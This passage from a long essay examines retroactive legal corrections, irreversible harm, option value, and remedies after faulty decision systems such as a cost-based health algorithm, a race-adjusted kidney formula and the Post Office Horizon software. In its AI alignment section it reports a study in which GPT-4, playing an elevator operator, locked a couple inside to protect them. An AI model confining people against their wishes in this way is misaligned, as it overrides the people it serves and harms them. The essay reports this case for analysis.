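James Madison had a different fear, which the Supreme Court mentioned in a footnote, that influential people would use retroactive laws to obtain special benefits at everyone else's expense. The clause of the 1991 Act that exempted the Wards Cove lawsuit is a good example of such a favor, although it made the Act less retroactive. A legislature can therefore favor influential people as much by refusing to correct the past as by correcting it.

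### Equal treatment, compensation and delay

The first argument for applying a correction retroactively is that, without it, people who suffered the same wrong are treated differently depending on when it happened. Section 102 allowed damages for a worker harassed on November 22, 1991, but not for one harassed two days earlier.

In 1999 Lord Goff, a judge in the House of Lords, said that prospective overruling, in which a court changes the law only for the future, "has no place in our legal system" because it applies the law unequally. The House of Lords accepted in 2005 that a court could do this in a wholly exceptional case, but *Retroactivity and Restraint* found no later English case in which a court had done so.

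The equal-treatment argument is harder to apply to legislatures. A judge who interprets a statute is supposed to say what it means for everyone, but a legislature openly makes a new rule, which has to start on some date. Every tax cut treats last year's taxpayers worse than this year's. Kaplow calls equal treatment of equals "deeply problematic" as an independent principle. Still, equal treatment is a good argument for restorative statutes. If Congress believes that the mechanics had a right to sue in 1986 and that the Court wrongly took it away, then in its view they were always the equals of a worker fired in 1992.

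Applying a new remedy to past conduct also lets victims recover their losses. Without it, the injured worker bears the loss, though people who argue from reliance tend to focus on the burden the remedy puts on the employer. In *Landgraf*, the Supreme Court admitted that a purely prospective reading would keep in use longer a system of remedies that Congress "obviously found wanting."

Third, retroactive correction reduces what defendants gain from delay. Thirteen months passed between President Bush's veto of the first civil rights bill and his signing of the second. The first bill's damages provision would have covered harassment during those months. The second bill's did not, so every employer that harassed or tolerated harassment in that period benefited from the delay, whether or not it had lobbied for it. A statute that applies from the date of the original bill, or from the date of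 the decision it corrects, removes this benefit. The Court listed a similar purpose among the legitimate reasons for retroactive laws, which is to stop people from evading a new statute just before it passes.

However, covering only pending cases gives plaintiffs a new reason to prolong weak appeals. Beswick (2020), in *Retroactive Adjudication*, argues that courts should apply new precedents to past events and limit the consequences with the maxim that equity helps the vigilant, not those who "sleep on their rights." By that standard, a worker who sued promptly and lost before an override deserves more help than one who never sued, but *Plaut* favors the one who never sued.

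### Corrections that lift a punishment

The objections change when nobody has to pay new damages. The table compares three kinds of correction.

| Objection | Damages from an employer for conduct already illegal | Shorter sentences for prisoners | Compensation from public funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of notice | Concerns only the amount | None | None |
| Reliance | Usually weak | Weak | None |
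| Unpopular targets | Depends on whom the statute covers | None | None, but Congress may favor some recipients |
| Finality | Strong only after a final judgment | Moderate | Weak |

Older law reflected this difference. Courts took the repeal of a criminal penalty to bar punishment for earlier acts too, until Congress replaced that rule for federal law. When Prohibition ended, the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of pending prosecutions. In a footnote to *Landgraf*, the Court endorsed the related principle that a government adopting a more generous rule should show "grace" to people whom the old rule disadvantaged.

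In Reason's *Why prisoners continue to serve sentences that Congress has deemed unjust* (2026), Jacob Sullum writes that keeping people in prison under penalties Congress has since found excessive makes "no logical or moral sense." He notes that the First Step Act, which reduced penalties for repeat drug offenders, passed the Senate 87 to 12 and the House 358 to 36. One of his examples is Keith Young. Ketanji Brown Jackson, then a trial judge, sentenced Young to a mandatory 20 years for a heroin offense in July 2018, five months before Congress passed the Act.

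The main argument against correcting the past is finality. Ethics Alarms' *Justice vs Process* (2016) describes Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson III hearing a challenge by a federal prisoner named Surratt. Wilkinson sympathized with him but feared that prisoners would bring new challenges every time the sentencing rules changed. "We're going to be swamped, literally swamped," he said. Correction can also be unfair to prosecutors, who may have dropped other charges because a mandatory minimum already guaranteed a long sentence.

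Judge Hill, dissenting in another prisoner's case, called a judicial system that values finality over justice "morally bankrupt," according to *President Obama's Department of Injustice* (2015). But he was writing about sentences that he considered illegal from the start. Young's 20 years were the lawful minimum when Jackson imposed them, and Congress changed the law afterwards. *The Case for Retroactive Criminal Sentencing Reforms* (2026), by the advocacy group Impact for Equity, traces many overly severe penalties to prejudice and misunderstanding. If that is right, those penalties were already mistakes when judges applied them, which makes them more like the sentences Hill criticized.

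Wilkinson's fear is a reason to limit how often prisoners can apply, but not a good reason to refuse them altogether. In the First Step Act, Congress made the earlier reduction in crack cocaine sentences retroactive, and about 4,000 prisoners benefited, according to Reason. A statute could give each eligible prisoner one application within a fixed period. The judge would not need to hold a new trial, because only the length of the sentence would be in question.

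Prison also differs from damages because it continues. USI's liability was for harassment that ended in 1986, whereas the government decides to hold a prisoner for each further year. Zuckerman (2023), in *When Prison Sentence Becomes Unconstitutional*, argues that imprisonment must always serve a recognized purpose of punishment, and that courts can release people whose sentences have become irrational. That would give judges more power than the Supreme Court allowed them in *Rutherford*. The argument is more persuasive as advice to Congress, since a legislature that thinks ten years is enough should be able to explain what purpose another ten would serve.

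Sullum is too quick to dismiss political compromise, though. The large majorities for the First Step Act may have depended on leaving most existing sentences alone, and a more generous bill might have failed and helped nobody. This explains why legislators accepted the deal in 2018, but Congress can still pass another law for the prisoners the Act left out.

### Paying from public funds

A legislature could also compensate victims itself. The Court called the damages in *Landgraf* retroactive partly because employers, not the public, would pay them. If Congress had created a fund for workers who lost their cases because of *Patterson*, no employer would have owed anything new. The fund could also have paid workers with final judgments against them, because no court would have had to reopen a case.

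One argument for such a fund is that the government caused the problem. Either the Court misread section 1981 or Congress wrote it too narrowly, and the workers had no control over that. Kaplow is skeptical of arguments like this because a government is a different kind of actor from a private wrongdoer. He also warns that public relief makes people careless about risk. That warning fits builders on a flood plain, but workers can do little to avoid a racist supervisor.

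A public compensation fund might make employers careless, because they would keep whatever they saved by discriminating while taxpayers who had done nothing wrong covered the loss. Administrators would also have to decide which claims were genuine, often without a trial record, and people who had never sued because of *Patterson* would find it especially hard to prove that they would have won. Congress could make employers contribute to the fund, but employers could then object, as USI did, to a new burden for past conduct.

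## Remedies that are withheld and harms that have no remedy

If Congress had created a fund for workers like Barbara Landgraf, the money could have helped her even years late, but it could not have changed her year at the plant in Tyler. Debates about retroactivity are mostly about money, which a debtor can usually pay late, so judges and scholars seldom need to ask whether anyone can undo the loss itself.

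Harm can remain after a correction because someone withholds a possible remedy, as when an employer could compensate an employee for harassment but no statute requires it to. Voters can persuade a legislature to provide that kind of remedy. Harm can also remain because no remedy exists, as when someone has died, and then the only useful effort is to prevent the error in the first place.

### What counts as irreversible

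A harm is irreversible if no available act can restore what the person lost, whether or not anyone can compensate them for it. A farmer whose old orchard burns down may be content with the insurance money, but it can't restore the trees.

Taken literally, this definition would make every harm irreversible. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that because time runs only one way, a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Nobody can reverse an act if we describe it narrowly enough. He adds that reversibility is often a matter of cost, since people can restore even a lost forest, though sometimes at a prohibitive price.

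To use the definition, we therefore have to say which state matters, how soon someone must restore it and what means they have. An employer that pays missing wages six months late, with interest, has restored the worker's bank balance, and the delay alone doesn't make the harm irreversible. But if she lost her apartment in the meantime, the state that matters is her housing rather than her bank balance.

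### Four harms

Unpaid damages for lost wages are the plainest example of a withheld remedy, because payment would replace the lost money. Landgraf sought damages for mental anguish. The Supreme Court denied her that compensation, but receiving it would not have undone the harm.

A prison sentence that legislators later consider too long is partly a withheld remedy and partly a loss beyond repair. Nobody can give back the years the prisoner has served. Congress could still spare him the years ahead, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Rutherford* stopped judges from using a change in the law as a reason to do so. For every year Congress spends deciding, he serves another year that it could have spared him. Delay does less lasting harm when the loss is unpaid wages, because interest can make up for much of it.

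Whether the harm from a disclosed secret can be undone depends largely on what the secret was. The owner of a leaked password can quickly change it, making the old one useless, but the owner of a leaked fingerprint cannot change it. Nor can someone who has read a stranger's diagnosis forget it on request. Still, a secret rarely reaches everyone at once, so a court may be able to keep a document from many others even after some people have read it.

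A person who has died cannot be brought back or compensated for the loss of their life. Their relatives can receive money for the income and company they have lost.

### Replacing the means or changing the ends

Some forms of compensation come much closer to repair than others. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, the political philosopher Goodin sets aside restitution, which gives back the lost thing itself, and distinguishes two other forms. Means-replacing compensation gives people other means to the same ends, such as an artificial leg, or an assistant who reads and writes for a blind person. Ends-displacing compensation leaves people as well off as before by helping them pursue different ends. His example is a Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved.

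Back pay is means-replacing, since the worker can use it as she would have used her wages. Damages for emotional pain are ends-displacing. Landgraf therefore sought the weaker form of compensation, although it was the only form anyone could have given her.

Many economists would see no important difference here. If someone is as satisfied after the loss and the payment as before, she seems to have no complaint. Goodin replies that she is as well off but "differently off," and that someone else made the change for her. He compares this to having your house sold without your consent. Even if the seller got an excellent price, one you would have accepted if asked, he has still wronged you.

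This reply is convincing when a government plans to inflict the loss. It matters less after an accident, when nobody can restore the victims' old lives, and Goodin agrees that they should then receive whatever compensation is available. But he objects to using the prospect of payment as an excuse for letting the harm happen. A government may pay £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by snipers, but it should not use that figure beforehand to decide whether to buy flak jackets. By the same reasoning, an employer could not justify tolerating harassment by setting aside money for the victims.

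People seem to recognize the difference when they buy insurance. Goodin borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser about a woman who would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10 to 5 percent, which implies that avoiding the disease is worth $100,000 to her. If an insurer offered her $100,000 of cover for another $5,000, she might sensibly refuse, because the money would not restore her breast. Thieves once stole a Constable painting worth £100,000 that its owners had insured for only £2,000. The vicar explained that the owners had never intended to sell it and could never replace it.

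### What courts call irreparable

American courts use a related idea when they decide whether to prevent a harm or let it happen and award damages. According to Rendleman's *The Inadequate Remedy at Law Prerequisite for an Injunction*, they have repeated for a century and a half that a plaintiff who wants an injunction must show that money cannot repair the injury or is an inadequate remedy for it. For example, a court might order someone not to cut down a neighbor's 300-year-old oak, but a builder whose supplier refuses to deliver ordinary gravel can buy it elsewhere and sue for the difference in price.

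An irreparable injury in this sense need not be irreversible. If someone takes a family portrait, a court can order its return, and should have good reason to, because money would be a poor substitute. Rendleman also treats damages as inadequate if they are less efficient, speedy and practical than an injunction. Damages are impractical when the company that owes them has no assets, so even a purely financial loss might count as irreparable. The legal category can therefore include harms that money cannot repair and harms that money could repair if the victim had any prospect of receiving it.

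Scholars disagree about how much the irreparable injury rule matters. Laycock, in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, surveyed more than 1,400 cases and concluded that it almost never affects the result. He argues that judges' real reasons for refusing an injunction concern the interests of the defendant or the legal system. *The Supreme Court and the New Equity* (2015) describes a revival in which eleven Supreme Court decisions entrenched the rule over about 15 years. *The S.B. 8 Injunction and the Questionable Principle that Equity Acts Only* (2021), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, questions whether the rule was ever sensible, since in ordinary life people would rather prevent a harm than pay for it later. That criticism is strongest for irreplaceable things, for which Goodin also prefers prevention.

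Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, connects the legal idea of irreparable harm with the wider idea of irreversibility. He calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if whatever can be done is not enough. In his 2008 essay, he argues that people who worry about irreversible environmental harm may mean either of two things. One is that the lost thing was unique, so no sum of money is equivalent to it; his main example is the extinction of a species. The other is that a decision made now closes off choices people may want when they know more, which he thinks fits climate change better.

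### A formula for the harm that remains

A simple formula can separate withheld repair from impossible repair. It does not come from Goodin, Sunstein or the courts, and serves here only as a way of keeping accounts:

remaining harm = Σ h(1 − ra)

Here h is the size of a harm if nobody does anything about it, r is the share of that harm that someone could still repair or prevent, and a is the share of this possible repair that the victim actually gets. Both r and a run from 0 to 1. Σ adds up the results for all the harms an error causes.

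Each harm then divides into two parts:

h(1 − ra) = h(1 − r) + hr(1 − a)

The part h(1 − r) is what nobody can repair, and hr(1 − a) is what someone could repair but does not.

Three cases show how this works:

- *Lost wages.* An employer unlawfully fires a worker, who loses $40,000 in pay. Payment would repair all of this, so r = 1, but the statute that provides for it does not reach her case, so a = 0. The whole $40,000 remains. If the employer settles for half, a rises to 0.5 and $20,000 remains.
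- *A published diagnosis.* A clinic accidentally puts a patient's diagnosis online. Call the harm 100 units. By taking the page down quickly, the clinic can prevent 30 of them, so r = 0.3. It does everything it can, so a = 1, but 70 units remain.
- *A sentence ten years too long.* A prisoner is serving 20 years when Congress decides that 10 would have been enough, but it leaves existing sentences alone. He has served 14 years, so 4 of the 10 extra years are gone and 6 lie ahead. That makes r = 0.6 and a = 0.

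| Case | h | r | a | Nobody can repair | Someone could repair but does not | Total remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | $40,000 | 1 | 0 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Published diagnosis | 100 units | 0.3 | 1 | 70 units | 0 units | 70 units |
| Long sentence | 10 years | 0.6 | 0 | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |

If Congress released the prisoner at once, 4 years of harm would remain. If it took another year to act, r would fall to 0.5 and 5 years of harm would remain, however generous the law.

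The three totals are in dollars, arbitrary units and years, so we cannot add them up. The same difficulty arises within a single case if the fired worker also loses her health insurance, her sleep and some of her friends. Adding such losses assumes a common scale, but Sunstein (1994), in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*, argues that people do not value different goods on a single scale. He concedes in the 2008 essay that people trade such goods against each other, and that policymakers cannot avoid putting at least an implicit price on them. We can use those prices in the formula, but doing so does not show that they are right.

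The value of r also depends on what we accept as repair. If any fair payment counts, Landgraf's employer could fully repair the distress it caused her, and r is 1. If only restoration and means-replacing compensation count, r is close to 0, and her case is more like the published diagnosis than the lost wages.

### The value of waiting

If nobody can repair a harm, it may be worth giving something up to learn more before acting. Arrow and Fisher worked out the economics of this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). As Sunstein recounts, they imagined a government choosing whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cutting, without yet knowing which would be worth more. The government can preserve the forest now and still allow logging later, but it effectively cannot reverse a decision to log.

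The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to delete an old archive. There is a 90 percent chance that nobody needs the records, in which case deleting them saves $10,000. Otherwise the company turns out to need them for a lawsuit and loses $60,000. In thousands of dollars, its options have these expected values:

- Delete the archive now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3.
- Spend 1 to find out whether anyone needs it, and delete it only if nobody does: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.
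- Delete it now but keep a backup, so that undoing a mistake costs 5: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5.

On average, the company comes out ahead if it deletes the archive at once, but it does much better by checking first. With a backup, it does slightly better by deleting without checking. This holds as long as undoing a mistake costs less than 10, because at 10 the two options are equal (9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8).

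*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) generalizes this idea. The value of keeping a choice open is the expected value of choosing after learning the facts, minus the value of the best choice made without them. Without a backup, this is 9 − 3 = 6 for the company, so it should be willing to pay up to 6 for the check. With a backup, it is only 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. The value cannot be negative, because someone who learns the facts can still make the choice they would have made anyway. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion.

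Suppose there is no backup, but the company can repair part of the loss afterwards at no extra cost. By the formula above, deleting the archive now is worth 9 − 6(1 − ra). Checking first is worth 8, so deleting now is better only if ra is greater than 5/6.

If the company owes customers nothing for losing their records, it no longer counts the loss of 60. Deleting the records at once is then worth at least 9 to the company, while checking first is worth only 8. Withholding a remedy therefore leaves the victims' harm unrepaired and also removes a reason to be careful, much as the lack of damages did for the employer that saved $20,000 by not preventing harassment.

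Waiting has this value only if someone can use the time to gather information, according to an OECD chapter on the method. If the company had learned nothing from the check, it would have spent 1 and faced the same gamble, now worth 2. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. In Sunstein's example, an injunction against using a logging road could keep workers from removing diseased trees while the infection spreads through the forest. The wait itself also harms the prisoner who has six extra years ahead of him.

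Judges face a similar choice when a plaintiff asks for a temporary order before trial. Brooks (2023) argues that they should weigh the value of keeping options open along with the merits, because the court can reconsider its decision later. On this view, a judge who expects to know more in six months should be especially reluctant to allow something that nobody could reverse by then.

### Amending a statute and changing an AI objective

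A legislature can make a correction retroactive because many of the things it governs are legal facts, such as who owes money to whom or how long the state may hold a prisoner. Congress could give the victims of the 1998 embassy bombings a right to punitive damages ten years later by writing it into a statute.

The developers of an AI system have no equivalent, because changing its objective, whether by retraining or new instructions, affects only what it does afterwards. The change does not recall emails the system has already sent. To repair the harm, someone has to separately find the people affected and restore what they lost or compensate them.

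Several recent papers use law as a guide to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) compares AI models with judges. A model uses patterns in its training data to answer a new request, much as a judge uses precedents to decide a new case. In both cases, the earlier examples can support more than one answer, and Caputo thinks theories of how judges should choose could help developers.

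In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles and then learns from the results. They liken writing the principles to legislation, applying them to adjudication, and training the model to enforcement. Because principles such as "minimize harm" can be read in several ways, the researchers tried rewriting ambiguous rules, as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. They also tried telling the interpreters how to read the rules. Both changes made a panel of interpreters significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations.

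The comparison with legislation works well for future behavior, since an amended principle applies to the next request as an amended statute applies to the next dispute, but it fails for past behavior. He and colleagues describe a conversation in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, played the operator of an elevator and had to follow Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. The city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple wanted to go to the lobby. The model locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out on the grounds that confining them any longer might do more harm than good. Had the passengers been real, neither the new decision nor a rewrite of the laws of robotics would have given them back the time they spent confined.

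For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to a pending case is an unfinished task. If a user changes the agent's instructions while it is halfway through sorting her files, the new instructions apply to the files it has not yet touched. Congress can make a new right cover the earlier events in a pending case, but the user can only ask the agent to repair what it did, and only if the files still exist. Some agent actions are much easier to undo than others.

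Developers can imitate one part of a retroactive law by running old decisions through the corrected system and listing those that now come out differently. They can use the list to identify people who may deserve a remedy, but those people are no better off until someone provides one.

In their survey *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should be designed to follow the law. One advantage they see is that legislatures and courts keep the law up to date, so the target for these systems changes "automatically." But the newest law does not always govern. If an AI system handling harassment claims applied the damages rules of 1991 to events in 1985, it would make the mistake the Supreme Court avoided in *Landgraf*. Kolt and colleagues also say that legal alignment is not primarily about who pays for the harm AI systems cause, which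 they leave to ordinary liability law. An AI system could therefore obey every current law and leave its earlier victims without a remedy.

The presumption against retroactivity protects people who made plans under the old rule, so it has little bearing on the change of objective itself. Developers owe a model no advance notice of the change, because the model has not bought shares or set a budget in reliance on its old objective. Kolt and colleagues also note that AI systems are not currently legal actors with rights and duties.

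But people do rely on AI systems' decisions. A faulty system might approve a loan that it should have refused, and the borrower might use the money to buy a house. If the bank corrects the system's objective, she loses nothing, because the change affects only later applicants. If the bank also cancels her loan to undo the error, she has the same complaint as anyone who relied on a law that a legislature then changed retroactively. Her reliance is a good reason for the bank to bear the cost of the mistake, but not a reason to delay correcting the objective.

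## Three decision systems corrected after people had been harmed

Institutions that correct a faulty decision system sometimes also try to remedy the harm it has already done to people. How much they can remedy depends on the kind of harm and on practical matters such as who kept the records. Three such systems are an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, a formula that doctors used to estimate kidney function, and the accounting software of the British Post Office.

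In all three cases, people with power over others trusted a number that was wrong. None of the systems was a modern AI agent, and only the health-care algorithm had a faulty objective. The kidney formula contained a mistaken adjustment for race, and the Post Office's software had bugs.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems offer extra help to some patients with complex needs, and many use commercial algorithms to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used one that affected millions of patients.

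The algorithm gave each patient a risk score by predicting how much their health care would cost. Cost was a convenient proxy for need because it is easy to measure and sick people's care usually costs more. But Black patients had worse access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. The algorithm could therefore predict costs accurately and still be wrong about who needed help.

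Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and can't easily take time off work, so she gets less care, and it costs $7,000. A program that accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000 would accept only the first woman. More data or a better model would not help the second, because $7,000 is an accurate prediction of her cost. If the designers had chosen to predict the number of serious conditions instead, the two women would have scored the same.

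*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* found this pattern on a large scale. At any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. In a program with 1,000 places, 288 would go to different people. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, and it removed most of the disparity.

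These figures describe which patients a corrected score would select. A patient the old score ranked too low three years earlier gains nothing from the new one unless a health system rescores its old records and contacts her. If her blood pressure is still uncontrolled, joining the program now could prevent later harm.

It would come too late for a stroke she had in the meantime. The health system would also find it hard to know whether the old score had caused that stroke, since extra care lowers the risk without removing it. It could estimate how many strokes the error had caused among the patients the score passed over, but it could rarely say which ones. Compensation would then have to go either to everyone the score had wrongly excluded or to nobody.

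### A race adjustment in a kidney formula

Doctors can't easily measure how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, so they usually estimate the rate from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The first widely used formula, from 1999, included the patient's race. Its designers argued that Black people have more muscle on average than white people, which would affect their creatinine levels. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call this a misconception without evidence.

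The original formula raised the estimate for every Black patient by 21 percent, and later versions raised it by 16 or 8 percent. A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, so the adjustment made Black patients look less ill than they were.

This mattered most at an estimate of 20. At or below that number, a patient can join the national waiting list for a kidney and start to build up waiting time, which gives her priority. Suppose a Black patient's estimate is 18 without the adjustment. With it, her estimate is 18 × 1.21 ≈ 21.8, so she doesn't qualify until her unadjusted estimate falls to 20 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 16.5. If her kidneys are failing slowly, that could take years. A patient can also start to build up time by going on dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, but one purpose of joining the list early is to avoid or shorten dialysis.

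Scholars in medicine and the social sciences questioned the adjustment for years. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force to examine it. Some experts thought that removing race would be an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought that a yes-or-no variable for race had never been scientific. In 2021 the task force recommended a formula that leaves out race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national waiting list, then banned the old calculations starting July 27, 2022, about 23 years after the first formula appeared.

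The ban was prospective, and OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (2022) describes its purpose that way. OPTN acknowledged that candidates already on the list had no way to regain the time they had lost. A Black patient who joined the list in August 2022 benefited from the new formula from the start, but one who had joined in June kept her late starting date.

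OPTN corrected this within six months through a second policy, which took effect on January 5, 2023. It gave each transplant program a year to tell everyone on its list about the change, identify the Black candidates who had lost waiting time, apply for their credit and confirm that it had finished. OPTN said the aim was to give candidates the waiting time they would have had under a formula without race.

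To get the credit, a candidate needed documents that met OPTN's criteria and showed that her estimate had been above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or less without it. For example, suppose a candidate's waiting time began in March 2021, but a blood test from June 2019 gave an estimate of 22 with the adjustment and 18 without it. Her program could get her starting date moved back to June 2019, which would add 21 months to her waiting time.

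### Who received the credit

In the policy's first six months, programs completed 6,103 credits, but only 12 of 232 programs had told OPTN that they had finished reviewing their lists. By January 2024, all 230 active programs had done so, according to OPTN (2024).

A study that Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published in March 2026 found that 21,119 candidates had received a credit by June 2025, HealthDay reports. The median credit was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. Half of the credits were between 0.9 and 3 years, and the longest was 21.2 years, according to ConsultantLive. The study covered 56,344 Black candidates, so about 37 percent of them received a credit. Many of the others probably received none because they had lost no time.

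A review of one large transplant center, Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, gives a better idea of who missed out. Obayemi and colleagues looked at 274 Black candidates there whom the national list had flagged as possibly eligible.

| What happened | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Received a credit | 109 |
| The center found no blood test that qualified | 104 |
| Had left the waiting list | 26 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
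| Had died | 9 |

The 26 people who already had a new kidney may have waited too long for it, but they no longer needed a better place in the queue. The credit also came too late for the nine who had died.

Some of the 104 candidates without a suitable blood test probably had tests at an emergency department, a family doctor's office or a commercial laboratory whose files the center could not see. Patients could still obtain those results, and Obayemi and colleagues suggest assigning staff to help them ask. But if nobody tested a patient's blood during the years in question, no one can show when her estimate would have crossed the threshold. Black patients are more likely than white patients to learn that they have kidney disease only when they need emergency dialysis, so those with the worst access to care may also find it hardest to prove their loss.

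The policy did nothing for people who never reached the list. It helps some people who join later, because programs must also check newly registered candidates, according to HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees transplants. But a high estimate could also delay a patient's referral to a specialist, and some patients must have died before anyone referred them. A kidney specialist quoted by ConsultantLive said getting onto the list "remains the challenge."

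The credit came close to true restoration for those who received it, because their place in the queue depended on a recorded date that OPTN could change. Khazanchi and colleagues linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, according to Boston Medical Center, where Khazanchi works. The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes may explain part of the increase. It is still better evidence of the policy's effect than the number of credited candidates who later received a kidney (2,867 by OPTN's April 2024 report), because many of them would have received one anyway.

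Moving some candidates up a queue moves others down through no fault of their own, and those others might have objected that they had planned around their old places. ConsultantLive reports that transplants increased for Black candidates without decreasing for anyone else, so this objection has much less practical force. It would have been weak anyway, because the candidates who stood to lose were ahead only because of the error.

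The credit could not undo the time patients had spent on dialysis. A candidate who was credited with three years and received a kidney the next month had still gone without one for those years.

### Horizon and the missing money

Postmasters run post office branches in Britain under contract. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in all of these branches. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show losses that had never happened, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry chaired by the former judge Sir Wyn Williams.

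Some Fujitsu employees knew about the problem before the launch. The inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. Yet the Post Office insisted that Horizon's figures were always accurate. It made thousands of postmasters pay for losses that did not exist, and between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted many of them and their staff in England and Wales. Public prosecutors brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Williams thinks courts across the United Kingdom probably convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence.

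Postmasters exposed the error themselves. They complained almost as soon as the system arrived, and in 2009 some of them formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. About 555 people sued the Post Office together, and in 2019 a High Court judge accepted their main arguments. Courts began to quash convictions in December 2020.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report* reports that the courts had cleared 111 people by July 2025. At that rate, the courts would have needed decades to deal with everyone.

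### Quashing convictions by statute

Parliament took over the job in May 2024. UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024) quashed every conviction in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met these conditions:

1. The alleged offense took place at least partly between September 23, 1996 and December 31, 2018.
2. The charge was theft, fraud, false accounting, money laundering, handling stolen goods or a related offense.
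3. The person was running a post office business or working in a post office at the time.
4. The alleged offense was connected with that work.
5. The business was using Horizon at the time.

In England and Wales, the prosecutor also had to be the Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor. The Scottish Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024* quashed similar convictions in Scotland.

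The Act quashed the convictions on May 24, 2024, the day it became law, without anyone having to apply. The government put their number in the hundreds in *POST OFFICE (HORIZON) CONVICTIONS QUASHED* (2024). Officials then had to take all reasonable steps to find and tell the people affected, or the representatives of those who had died. The law treats each conviction as if a court had quashed it on appeal, so the usual rules on compensation for miscarriages of justice can apply.

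The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* quashed every conviction that met its conditions, whether or not the person was innocent and whether or not the prosecutor had relied on Horizon's figures. Its official notes describe this as quashing convictions "on a blanket basis." The Act would also have cleared a postmaster who really had stolen from the till in 2005. Parliament accepted this risk to help the innocent quickly. That seems a reasonable choice, because a court looking at a case from 2003 might find that the paperwork was gone and the main witness was dead, and some victims were too worn out to face another court.

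The Act still doesn't cover a conviction if the Court of Appeal had already dismissed an appeal or refused permission to bring one, though the person can appeal again. Someone whose early appeal failed may therefore be worse off than someone who never appealed. In *Plaut*, by contrast, the investors lost out because they did not appeal.

The Act also excludes cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions. The department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters in benefit fraud cases with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Those cases therefore need a separate review, which had still made little progress in July 2026.

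### What the money has covered

Quashing a conviction restores a person's legal status but doesn't return any money. Several compensation schemes are supposed to do that. The table shows where they stood on July 31, 2026, according to the British government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

| Scheme | Who it is for | Paid (£ million) | Full claims received | Settled |
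|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | People who paid for false losses | 1,026 | 14,609 | 12,260 |
| Appeals from that scheme | People unhappy with their offer or settlement | 17 | 120 | 26 |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | Those who sued together and had no conviction | 235 | 486 | 457 |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People whose convictions were quashed | 319 | 535 | 505 |
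| Overturned Convictions scheme (closed in June 2025) | People cleared by the courts | 68 | – | – |

More than 13,300 claimants had been paid a total of about £1.666 billion. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reported that by late October the total had passed £1.7 billion, 87 percent of claims had been settled, and the government had set a deadline of summer 2027 for new applications.

Claimants received much of this money as fixed sums. People with quashed convictions can accept £600,000 without proving their losses, and most others can accept £75,000. Williams noted that some people who took the smaller sum probably received more than their claims were worth, but he thought the Horizon Shortfall Scheme would have been overwhelmed without that offer. Claimants with larger losses have to choose between a quick payment that may be too low and a long assessment.

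Williams criticized the "egregious delays." When he spoke in July 2025, more than 300 people may have been waiting for about five years. Some elderly claimants told the inquiry they feared having little time left to use the money, and others died before receiving all they were owed. The schemes' administrators had spent £126.1 million on lawyers by the end of June 2026, not counting the claimants' own legal fees, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). Fujitsu's contribution was still unsettled that month, when a parliamentary committee urged the company to make an interim payment "immediately," according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

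### Prison, bankruptcy and death
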